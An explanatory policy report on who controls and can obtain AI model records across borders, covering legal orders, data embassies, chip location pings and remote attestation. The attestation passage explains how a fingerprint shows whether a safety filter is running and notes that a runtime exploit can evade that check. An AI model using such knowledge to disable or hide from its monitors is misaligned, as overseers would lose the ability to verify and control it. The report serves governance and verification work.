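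Who receives an incident report matters as much as how soon it is due. A report to California's emergency office would have warned the Australian government only if a California official had chosen to pass it on. The EU's rule for high-risk systems is better because the report goes to the country where the incident occurred, but the rule covers only incidents within the EU. None of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to warn a foreign victim directly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

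### When the off switch is in another country

A company that can shut down a harmful model in another country can also shut down a useful one there, perhaps on its own government's orders. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the Australian government's desire for more control over foreign developers. Other governments worry that foreign developers, or their home countries, already have too much control over the models used within their borders.

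Microsoft's withdrawal of services from Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, in 2025 supports both views. On August 6, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, mostly in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

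Microsoft could see little of what its customer was doing. Its investigators did not open the unit's content, because the company had promised customers privacy. Instead, they relied on business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, which supported parts of the reporting by showing that Israel's defense ministry was using AI services, as well as storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access. Microsoft could therefore confirm a specific accusation, but would have struggled to discover the surveillance on its own.

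Microsoft withdrew the services 50 days after the first report. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands and planned to store them with Amazon. Microsoft could refuse further service, but it could not stop the unit from using copies elsewhere. The Dutch government had territorial authority over the machines, but the decision to cut off the services came from Microsoft's headquarters in the United States.

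Critics of the surveillance saw the decision as overdue enforcement of the company's rules. A defense ministry in any other country could see it as a warning that an American company might disable the ministry's systems during a war. In a less sympathetic case in July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned it. India had not joined those sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

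Nayara's case shows that local courts can help when the supplier has a large business in the country. They are less useful when the supplier has no local presence, or when its own government has ordered the shutdown and threatens heavier penalties than the court does.

In April 2025, Microsoft tried to reassure European governments by promising to go to court against any government order to suspend its European cloud services. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary. The code would help those partners keep the services running for a while, but they would soon need security updates, spare parts and new models.

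A state that runs its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry about a foreign supplier shutting it down, but it loses the supplier's help in stopping the model if it becomes dangerous. A contract could instead require both the supplier and a local official to approve any shutdown, which would protect the country from coercion. But if the local official were misusing the model, the supplier could not stop the misuse. A better compromise might let the supplier cancel individual accounts immediately but require notice, or a court's approval, before it shuts down a whole country's service.

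### When the region itself fails

A country with local machines, local staff and a friendly supplier can still lose its AI services. In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

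Amazon divides each region into several "availability zones", separate groups of data centers, so that customers' systems can keep running if one zone fails. The UAE region has three, and the attacks seriously disrupted two of them. Customers that had spread their systems across zones to guard against a fire or a power cut were not prepared for the disruption of two zones.

Latency did not stop them from moving, since a round trip between Dubai and Frankfurt takes perhaps 75 ms. The harder problems are capacity and law. Frankfurt needs enough idle accelerators to take on the extra work, and the customer needs permission to send its data there. A bank that must keep customer records in the UAE could have to either break the rule or close the service. Ukraine lifted its restrictions just in time, but a government that waits until the first strike may act too late to save the data.

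Damage to a data center can disrupt oversight as well as the service. If the provider keeps its only abuse log there, investigators lose the evidence of any earlier misuse. A copy abroad would survive, and encrypting it with keys held in the provider's own country would make it hard for the foreign host to read.

Estonia has gone further by arranging legal protection for its copies. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps backups of important government databases in a data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's authorities may not enter or search that space without Estonia's consent. An AI company could also store its incident logs abroad, but it could not get the same immunity without an agreement between two governments.

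## Which authorities can lawfully obtain records of what a model did?

An authority can obtain a record only if someone kept it. If a company holds the record, any authority with power over that company can usually obtain it, even if it is stored in another country. Storing it abroad can, however, leave the company facing contradictory orders from two governments.

Authorities can obtain records of what a model did in three main ways. Criminal investigators order a company to hand over evidence of a crime. Civil courts order the parties to a lawsuit to preserve evidence and disclose it. Regulators demand documents, logs or access to the model to check whether a company is following the rules.

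| Legal tool | Who can receive the order | What must exist | Is storage abroad a defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant or subpoena | A provider under US jurisdiction | Data the provider holds or controls | No |
| EU e-Evidence order | A covered provider that offers services in the EU | Data already in storage | No |
| Mutual legal assistance | Anyone the assisting country can order | Data that still exists when that country acts | No, if the assisting country has power over the holder |
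| US civil court order | Parties to the lawsuit, and sometimes others | Relevant data; the court can also forbid deletion | Usually not |
| EU AI Act demand | Companies that offer models or AI systems in the EU | Required documents, logs under the company's control, or the model | No |

### American warrants

Storing data abroad used to be a good defense against a U.S. warrant. In 2013, prosecutors in a drug case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. Congress ended that defense in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. Its central provision, 18 U.S.C. § 2713, requires providers to preserve or disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the country.

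The law covers companies that carry communications or offer computer storage or processing to the public, which probably includes most AI services. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in a child abuse investigation.

The legal process investigators need depends on which records they want. For metadata, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* requires a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", though a subpoena is enough for basics such as the customer's name, payment details and session times. It sometimes allows a subpoena for the text of messages too, but the Justice Department has generally used warrants for text since an appeals court ruling in 2010. A safety flag is harder to classify as metadata or content. US law treats anything that reveals a message's meaning as content, so investigators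 may need a warrant to learn that a classifier labeled a request "malware".

Investigators can also tell a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek an order, and can extend this by another 90 days. They don't need a judge's approval for this, which matters when a log expires after 30 days.

Providers have little room to object that an order for a customer's text would break another country's law. The statute allows this objection only within 14 days, and only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States and the other country has a CLOUD Act agreement. India has no such agreement, so if a US court ordered OpenAI to disclose the Mumbai hospital's prompts, the company could only appeal to comity, an older and vaguer principle of respect for foreign law.

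In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's approval, though he said it had not happened. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data* (2026) concludes that no US provider can promise to keep Canadian data beyond the reach of US orders, wherever it stores the data.

### How other governments get records from American companies

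US law generally bars American providers from giving the text of customers' messages directly to a foreign government. The CLOUD Act allows the US government to lift that bar through agreements with countries that meet certain conditions. Police in those countries can then send orders straight to the provider. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) reports that only the UK and Australia have such agreements and that talks with the EU and Canada have stalled.

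Barry Appleton, a critic of the CLOUD Act, reports in *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data* that UK authorities sent more than 20,000 direct requests under the British agreement in two years, nearly all to intercept communications. That suggests investigators mostly want to follow a suspect's future messages, which is a different task from reconstructing what a model did last month.

Australia's agreement would not have helped with the Medicare breach. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2523* bars a foreign government from using an agreement to target a "United States person", which includes companies incorporated in the United States, such as OpenAI. The agreement could help Australian police investigate a foreign customer who misused an OpenAI model, but not OpenAI itself.

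Countries without an agreement rely on mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence. India has had a treaty for this with the United States since 2005. To get a prompt from OpenAI, Indian investigators would send a request through their home ministry to the US Justice Department. If the department approved, an American prosecutor would ask a US court to order OpenAI to disclose the prompt, and the two governments would pass it back to the investigators.

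This process has safeguards, since officials in both countries examine the request, but it is slow. In 2013, a US presidential review group estimated that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. OpenAI's default abuse log lasts 30 days. Even if US authorities preserved the log immediately and extended the preservation once, that would protect it for only six months.

Metadata is easier to get than content because US law lets providers give foreign governments non-content records voluntarily. OpenAI could tell Indian police which account sent a request without waiting for the treaty process.

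### The EU's direct orders

Since August 18, 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, has let an authority in one member country directly order a provider in another to produce or preserve evidence "regardless of the location of the data". Denmark does not take part. A provider based outside the EU must name a representative or office in the EU to receive orders if it has a substantial connection with the EU, such as a large number of users there.

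*The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework* (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026) explains the procedure. The provider normally has 10 days to produce the data, or 8 hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. A preservation order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30 days. If a provider ignores an order, the country where it has its representative or office can fine it up to 2% of its worldwide annual revenue.

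The EU's e-Evidence Regulation covers only data the provider has already stored when the order arrives, as Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* points out. Providers can object that they don't have the requested data. A service with zero data retention (ZDR) might not be covered at all, because the regulation applies to services that process users' data only if storage is a defining part of what they offer. A chatbot that saves conversations fits that description better.

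The system started before many countries were ready. As of June 2026, more than three-quarters of member countries had not fully passed the national laws requiring companies to name a representative. Ireland, where most large foreign technology companies have their EU offices, passed its law on July 15, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026). Without a named representative, a prosecutor in Lyon might not know where to send an order.

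### When one country demands what another forbids

The EU's new power conflicts with the American bar on giving text to foreign governments. If a French judge ordered OpenAI's Irish office to produce a suspect's conversations, Ireland could fine the company for refusing, while US law might forbid it to comply. The regulation lets a court weigh the two countries' interests, but people at a workshop described in a DFRLab paper thought this was "more bark than bite". No court had yet decided how to weigh them. Microsoft funded the paper and is subject to both laws, though the paper mainly criticizes both governments for letting talks on an agreement freeze.

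Europe also limits disclosure to foreign authorities. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty (National Law Review, *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities*, 2024). Without such an agreement, a company may still have another legal ground for sending the data, but it can't rely on the order alone.

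China's restriction is stricter. Under its Data Security Law, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without government approval, and its personal data law applies the same rule to personal information. In serious cases, the authorities can impose fines of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and can close the business. Richardson and colleagues note that China, like the United States, also legally requires its own companies to comply with government data requests wherever they store the data.

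A prosecutor in Lyon who wanted a conversation from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that stores users' data in China, could therefore send a valid EU order and still get nothing. France could ask the country where DeepSeek's European representative is based to impose a fine, but neither country could search the servers in China.

In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American judges may order a party to produce evidence even if a foreign blocking law forbids it. Judges consider, among other factors, how important the evidence is and whether it is available another way. A company that receives such an order must choose between risking a US penalty for refusing and a foreign penalty for complying.

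Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that states hosting the machines can impose their rules more easily than states legislating from abroad, because other governments may contest foreign orders. This argument holds for a country with no power over the operator. The United States depends less on hosting the machines itself because American companies run much of the capacity in other countries.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

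A copyright lawsuit in New York led to the largest known order to preserve AI conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

The order covered temporary chats and answers sent through the API, the interface that business software uses, according to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025). It applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected products as the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and the API when used without zero data retention (ZDR). ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt.

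API customers with zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their text. If the Mumbai hospital had been using the API with default settings, a court in Manhattan would have stopped OpenAI from deleting its patients' notes.

At first, the preservation order had no regional exceptions. On October 9, the court approved a deal between the two sides. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of September 26, after 136 days. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

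That exception depended on where users were rather than where OpenAI stored their data. It did not cover users in India, so a chat that someone in Mumbai deleted in June 2025 could remain in OpenAI's legal archive. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 websites, wherever the requests came from. One of those websites belongs to the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper that is not a party to the case.

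OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved data and that it would not give the data to the publishers at that time. The publishers also wanted a separate sample of 20 million anonymized consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Judge Wang's order to produce the whole sample, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Stein also rejected the argument that producing the whole sample would invade users' privacy.

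The parties are still fighting over the evidence. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November, they were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright dispute (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

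The Times was suing OpenAI itself, an advantage most private litigants lack. A company suing an American provider's customer usually can't get that customer's messages from the provider. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), an Indian company wanted an Indian citizen's emails for a lawsuit in Australia, and a US appeals court refused because American privacy law protects foreign customers too. If the supplier in Singapore sued the Mumbai hospital over its deleted stock records, it would have to seek the agent's logs from the hospital or get the hospital's consent to obtain them from the provider.

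OpenAI has used both location and a conflict of laws as defenses in India. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024 and asked the court to make it delete stored copies of ANI's work. In January 2025, OpenAI told the court that it had no office or servers in India, and that deleting training data would break its duty to preserve evidence in the United States. OpenAI has since announced an office in New Delhi, which weakens its argument about location but not the one about US law.

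### What AI regulators can inspect

The EU AI Act gives regulators access to a model without necessarily giving them users' conversations. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must prepare, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it test a model through an API or other technical means, and request the source code, if the documents aren't enough or if it is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU.

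These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company or its servers are. Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, with an exception for some open-source models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market. A company with no European business could ignore these powers, but it would have little reason to offer its model in the EU.

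Model access is useful for finding out what a model tends to do. The Commission could give a medical chatbot 1,000 invented patient histories and count how often it recommends a dangerous dose. It couldn't use the same test to learn what the chatbot told a particular doctor in March, especially if the developer has changed the model since.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and business users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. National authorities can demand logs from a provider, but only "to the extent such logs are under [the provider's] control". If a hospital that uses the system holds the logs itself, the authority has to ask the hospital. Most of these duties won't apply until December 2027 or later.

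Europe's privacy regulators already have a broader power to read conversations. Under the GDPR, they can demand access to all the personal data they need for an investigation and enter a company's premises. A privacy regulator could therefore see a prompt that an AI regulator had no legal reason to request.

### The hospital's records

The table below assumes that the Mumbai hospital uses OpenAI's API directly, with the default abuse log stored in the United States, and keeps its own copy of every request.

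| Record | Who holds it? | Can an Indian court compel it? | Can a US court compel it? | Can a regulator compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The hospital; OpenAI for up to 30 days | Yes, from the hospital; OpenAI's copy usually needs US help | Yes, from OpenAI | Indian regulators can, from the hospital |
| Outputs | The same | The same | The same | The same |
| Metadata | The hospital; OpenAI | Yes, from the hospital; OpenAI may volunteer its copy | Yes, from OpenAI | Indian regulators can, from the hospital |
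| Safety flags | OpenAI | Usually only with US help | Yes, from OpenAI | Uncertain for Indian regulators, because OpenAI holds them abroad |

Indian courts and police can order anyone to produce evidence in that person's "possession or power", a test much like the American one. In a cyber incident, CERT-In can demand information from the hospital. From May 2027, India's Data Protection Board will be able to summon witnesses and inspect data. The EU AI Act applies only if someone uses the model's output in the EU.

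Indian authorities can therefore get almost everything from the hospital, without access to a server in Virginia. They need American help mainly if the hospital has deleted its copy, is itself under suspicion, or never received the record, as with OpenAI's safety flags. US prosecutors can order OpenAI to produce its copy, but they probably can't compel a hospital that does no business in the United States.

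The next table changes one fact at a time, except that its second row also removes the hospital's own copy.

| Change | Who has readable text? | What can an Indian court get? | What can a US court get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR | The hospital | Text from the hospital | Metadata, and any flags OpenAI keeps |
| ZDR, and the hospital keeps no copy | Nobody | The hospital's system logs | Metadata, and any flags OpenAI keeps |
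| The hospital alone controls the keys | The hospital | Text from the hospital | Encrypted text and metadata |
| Amazon runs the model in India | The hospital; Amazon for flagged text, up to 30 days | Text from the hospital and Amazon | Flagged text, if the American parent controls it |
| An Indian company runs an open-weight model in India | The hospital, and the host if it keeps logs | Whatever either has kept | Usually nothing |

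With ZDR and no hospital copy, no country's authorities can obtain the content of past requests. An Indian judge could still learn that a doctor used the model at 3:14 p.m., and an American judge could learn the size of the request. Investigators might be able to capture future requests with a wiretap order, which requires stronger justification in the United States than an ordinary warrant.

Encryption protects records from an order served on the provider only if the provider can't use the keys. Many business services let the provider's software use a customer's key while the service is running. A US court could find that the provider controls the readable text until the customer withdraws permission. If only the hospital can use the key, an order for readable text has to go to Mumbai. Indian officials can demand help with decryption, and refusing can lead to up to seven years in prison.

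When customers hold the logs, the order also goes to them. The customer then knows about the investigation from the start, which protects an innocent hospital but could warn a guilty one. The US Justice Department already has a policy of seeking a business's data from the business rather than its cloud company when practical. Daskal wants Congress to write that policy into law.

Hosting Amazon's service in India does little to change American access to its logs. Indian police gain a local company they can order to hand over logs, but US prosecutors may still obtain the same logs through Amazon's headquarters. To prevent this, the hospital would need an operator with neither a controlling parent nor substantial business in the United States, and it would have to give up OpenAI's newest models.

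### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center, or part of one, where the host country agrees to give up some of its legal power to another state. The best-known example is Estonia's backup site in Luxembourg, which needed a treaty because a server room doesn't automatically have diplomatic protection. Estonia owns the equipment, which holds databases such as its population and land registers.

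Saudi Arabia proposed a much broader version in April 2025. Its draft Global AI Hub Law describes three types of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government uses a data center for itself under a treaty with Saudi Arabia.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the data center under an agreement with a foreign government, whose law applies there.
- In a virtual hub, a company in Saudi Arabia stores customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state, and Saudi courts help enforce that state's orders.

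If India were an approved state, the Mumbai hospital could use a model in a virtual hub near Riyadh, and an Indian court could demand the logs with Saudi help. This would be faster than a request to a foreign government with no duty to apply Indian law. Saudi Arabia would benefit because customers who distrust its courts might still rent its data centers.

The protection has a large gap because the host country's promise doesn't bind anyone else. If Amazon ran the hub, Saudi Arabia could give up its claim to the hospital's logs, but a US court could still order Amazon to produce them. Estonia avoids this problem by running its own systems.

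Immunity can also block legitimate investigations. If someone used a model in a private hub to attack Saudi hospitals, Saudi police might need the foreign government's permission to examine the machines. A government responsible for the attack would presumably refuse. A treaty could allow a joint inspection after a serious incident, but each exception would make the hub less attractive to governments that want secrecy.

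A host country also keeps physical control of the building. It could cut off the electricity during a dispute or repeal the law, and the customer would have little practical protection. Data embassies are therefore better suited to storing backups than the only copy of an incident log.

### Safety oversight and surveillance

A safety regulator usually wants to know how a model behaves, while police want to know what a person did. A regulator checking whether a model gives dangerous medical advice could test it directly or read 10,000 conversations with the names removed, but a detective investigating one doctor needs that doctor's name and exact words. Police can also use logs that a company keeps for safety, so keeping those logs longer gives both regulators and police access to more records.

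The laws contain several safeguards against speculative searches. A US warrant requires probable cause. Orders under a CLOUD Act agreement must concern a serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and be open to review by an independent authority. They may not be used to infringe free speech. Every five years, the US government must decide whether to renew its finding that the foreign country's laws protect privacy and civil liberties.

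The e-Evidence Regulation requires a judge to approve orders for text and generally limits them to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The country that hosts the provider's representative can refuse an order that clearly violates fundamental rights or legal privilege. People can challenge orders for their data in court. The EU AI Act requires regulators to keep trade secrets and other confidential information private, though this protects companies more than their users.

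Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. Salgado and colleagues note that a provider receives only a certificate summarizing a European order, so it may not notice flaws in the order itself. In an emergency, the other country's objection can arrive after the police have read the text. In the United States, courts can't review the Attorney General's finding that a foreign government qualifies for an agreement.

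The British agreement has also led to a dispute over encryption. Under the CLOUD Act, agreements may not create a duty to decrypt data, but Daskal reports that the UK used its agreement to support a decryption order against Apple. Daskal, who supports more agreements, wants Congress to ban that use. Citizen Lab's *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025) opposes a Canadian agreement altogether, partly because it would let US police demand data directly from Canadian providers.

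India's safeguards are weaker still, because its Information Technology Act lets senior officials order interception or decryption without a judge, and a committee of other officials reviews the orders. Keeping the hospital's logs in Mumbai would make them easier to use both in a safety investigation and against a doctor who had criticized the government.

The New York case doesn't fit neatly into either category. The publishers wanted evidence about OpenAI's product and did not suspect its users of wrongdoing, yet the court made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted. Removing names reduces the harm to privacy, but people often tell a chatbot where they work, what illness they have or whom they are divorcing. A safety regulator that demanded a large sample of logs would create the same problem. It could reduce the risk by asking the company to run an agreed search and return only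 counts, but it would then have to trust the company's search.

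## Can an outsider verify where a model is running?

An outsider usually can't verify where a model is running, so customers and regulators mostly have to trust the provider. Timing a signed reply can prove that a particular chip is within a certain distance, and trusted hardware can show which software a machine has loaded, but the largest AI services don't give their customers either kind of proof. Neither method works well against a government that runs a model on its own machines.

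### What a provider merely asserts

Suppose an American bank pays Anthropic's surcharge to keep inference in the United States. Each response includes a field with the location where inference ran, and Anthropic's sample code prints it so developers can check. The field helps developers catch mistakes, such as failing to request US processing. But Anthropic's system fills it in, so the bank can't tell a false value from a true one.

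A regional web address proves even less, because it shows only where a request enters the provider's network. Ansari found that the regional logs AI services offer are similarly limited. They record where a service admitted and routed a request, but not which hardware answered it. A contract lets the bank sue if the provider breaks its promise, but doesn't help the bank detect the breach.

Audits are better because an outsider looks at the machines, though a dishonest company can stage a visit. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the men allegedly replaced the missing equipment with dummy servers that had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local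 law firm during the inspection. Even an honest audit covers only the day of the visit, and a provider can send requests elsewhere the next day.

The bank can't locate the model by timing its answers, because models respond too slowly. The quickest first token in llmlatency.dev's October test took 440 ms, long enough for a signal to reach a point 44,000 km away through fiber and return. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the model could be anywhere. The server that accepts the connection replies much faster, but it may forward the request to a model in another country.

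### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based verification avoids this problem by giving the chip a much simpler task than running a model. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and the time taken. The random number prevents the operator from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature prevents a nearby computer from answering for a chip far away.

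If the signed reply arrives within 10 ms, the chip is within 1,000 km by fiber, since each 100 km adds at least 1 ms to the round trip. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fiber, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum. A cautious verifier would therefore allow for 1,500 km:

300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because the 10 ms also includes delays from indirect cable routes and network equipment, and the time the chip takes to sign.

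Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that a ping can show that a chip is no farther away than it should be. A slow reply proves very little, because a nearby chip could take 80 ms to answer if the network is congested or its owner delays the reply on purpose. GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

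Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private cables to make a chip look closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet routes. A 30 ms reply suggests a distance of about 2,000 km on a typical route, but the chip could be 3,000 km away over a perfectly straight fiber. A verifier can avoid being fooled this way by using the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 4,500 km, but this makes the check less precise. The wider limit doesn't help if the smugglers control the landmark or have copied the chip's key.

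### Combining several landmarks

Suppose the hospital in Mumbai wants to know whether a chip supposedly in Hyderabad is really in India. Landmarks in Mumbai and Chennai each send the chip a random number.

| Landmark | Signed reply | Farthest by fiber | Farthest at the vacuum limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 9 ms | 900 km | 1,350 km |
| Chennai | 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km |

If the signals traveled by fiber, the chip must be in India, because the circles around Mumbai and Chennai overlap only in southern India and the sea nearby. The Mumbai reply alone would not rule out Karachi, Pakistan, but Karachi is too far from Chennai. Sri Lanka is close enough to Chennai but too far from Mumbai.

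At the vacuum limit, however, the overlap grows to include the northern tip of Sri Lanka. Adding a landmark in Delhi wouldn't necessarily help, because its circle would also include Sri Lanka. One nearby landmark can help more than several distant ones. If a landmark in Hyderabad received a reply in 2 ms, the chip would have to be within 300 km even at the vacuum limit, and that whole circle is in India or over the sea.

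Near a border, even nearby landmarks can't show which country a chip is in. If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore within 1 ms, it is within 100 km by fiber, a range that includes the data centers in Johor, Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. A building 25 km farther away adds only 0.25 ms to the round trip, less than the ordinary variation on many networks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites chip users near the borders of countries under export controls as a case that needs unusually high accuracy.

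The hospital would also learn nothing about the model. A chip in Hyderabad sends the same signed reply whether it is summarizing patient notes, generating cartoons or doing nothing. A dishonest provider could keep a hundred chips in India to answer landmarks while sending the hospital's requests to Virginia.

### Tracking exported chips

Most proposed delay-based checks are meant to stop chip smuggling and usually need less precision than the hospital does. If a chip sold to a company in Malaysia answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 ms, it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km from Singapore.

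IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), an early proposal, argued that software alone could add location checks to chips relatively cheaply. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it estimated that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Developers have since built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100 chips. Avellar and Grunewald think a full system could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

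The checks work only once a chip is installed and connected, so a smuggler could divert it during shipping. Avellar and Grunewald suggest keeping a central register of chips and their approved locations. A registered chip that never replies would then attract attention, though its location would still be unknown. They also propose picking chips at random and requiring their owners to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

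CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious in its September 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*. It prefers pings followed by physical inspections to any other method, because the combination would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also finds significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers, since a chip company checking its own customers could have a conflict of interest.

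Nvidia already has some of the technology needed to check where a chip is. In December 2025, it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that customers can use to monitor their chips across data centers. The software could indicate which country a chip is in. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing location checks, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips, based on how long chips take to communicate with its servers. Because the software is optional, it won't catch a smuggler who leaves it off.

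The US Congress may soon require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the mechanism could be a ping, a facility inspection or a statement from the company. If the department accepted company statements, the law would add little to what exporters already promise.

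The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm his account. The working H100 prototype makes the association's claim hard to accept for the basic technique, but it doesn't show that the checks would resist a determined smuggler.

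By July, lawmakers were trying to add three chip-export measures to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to add them to the bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The measures were not yet law in early December, but they have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

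In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that the bill's March text allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones. A company that knows the date can move its chips before the auditors arrive. The bill also doesn't require a way to disable a chip remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which is campaigning for the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

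These checks would inform American officials about chips that US law controls, but the hospital in Mumbai would not automatically see the results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that cloud customers could also use location checks to confirm that their data is processed under the right country's laws. To do so, the hospital would need to connect its own request to a particular chip.

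### What remote attestation adds

Remote attestation can make that connection. Hardware signs a statement of the software it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. Confidential computing uses this method to give customers cryptographic proof.

When a machine starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of that software. A remote customer sends a random number, and the hardware signs it together with the fingerprint. The customer uses the manufacturer's public records to check that the signature came from genuine hardware, then compares the fingerprint with an approved one.

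If the fingerprint covers the model's parameters, it also identifies the model. The fingerprint would change if a provider quietly replaced a 16-bit model with a 4-bit version, or retrained the model to stop refusing harmful requests. But the customer needs a trustworthy fingerprint to compare it with. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models' parameters secret, so an outsider would have to rely on the developer, or on an auditor with access to the parameters, to provide one. Without a trustworthy reference, matching fingerprints show only that the model hasn't changed since the last check.

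Attestation can also show whether a monitor is active, if the fingerprint covers the input filter and the software that sends every request through it. An inspector could then confirm, without reading any prompts, that nobody had removed the filter. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the filter works well or whether anyone reads its alerts. An attacker who exploits a flaw while the software is running may leave the startup fingerprint unchanged, so repeated checks help only if the hardware measures the software again.

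Attestation alone doesn't reveal location, because a machine in Virginia and one in Hyderabad can run identical software. The hospital would need to combine the two methods:

1. Its software checks that a machine is running the approved model and filter.
2. A landmark in Hyderabad gets a signed reply from the same machine within 2 ms.
3. The hospital encrypts the patient's notes so that only that machine can read them.

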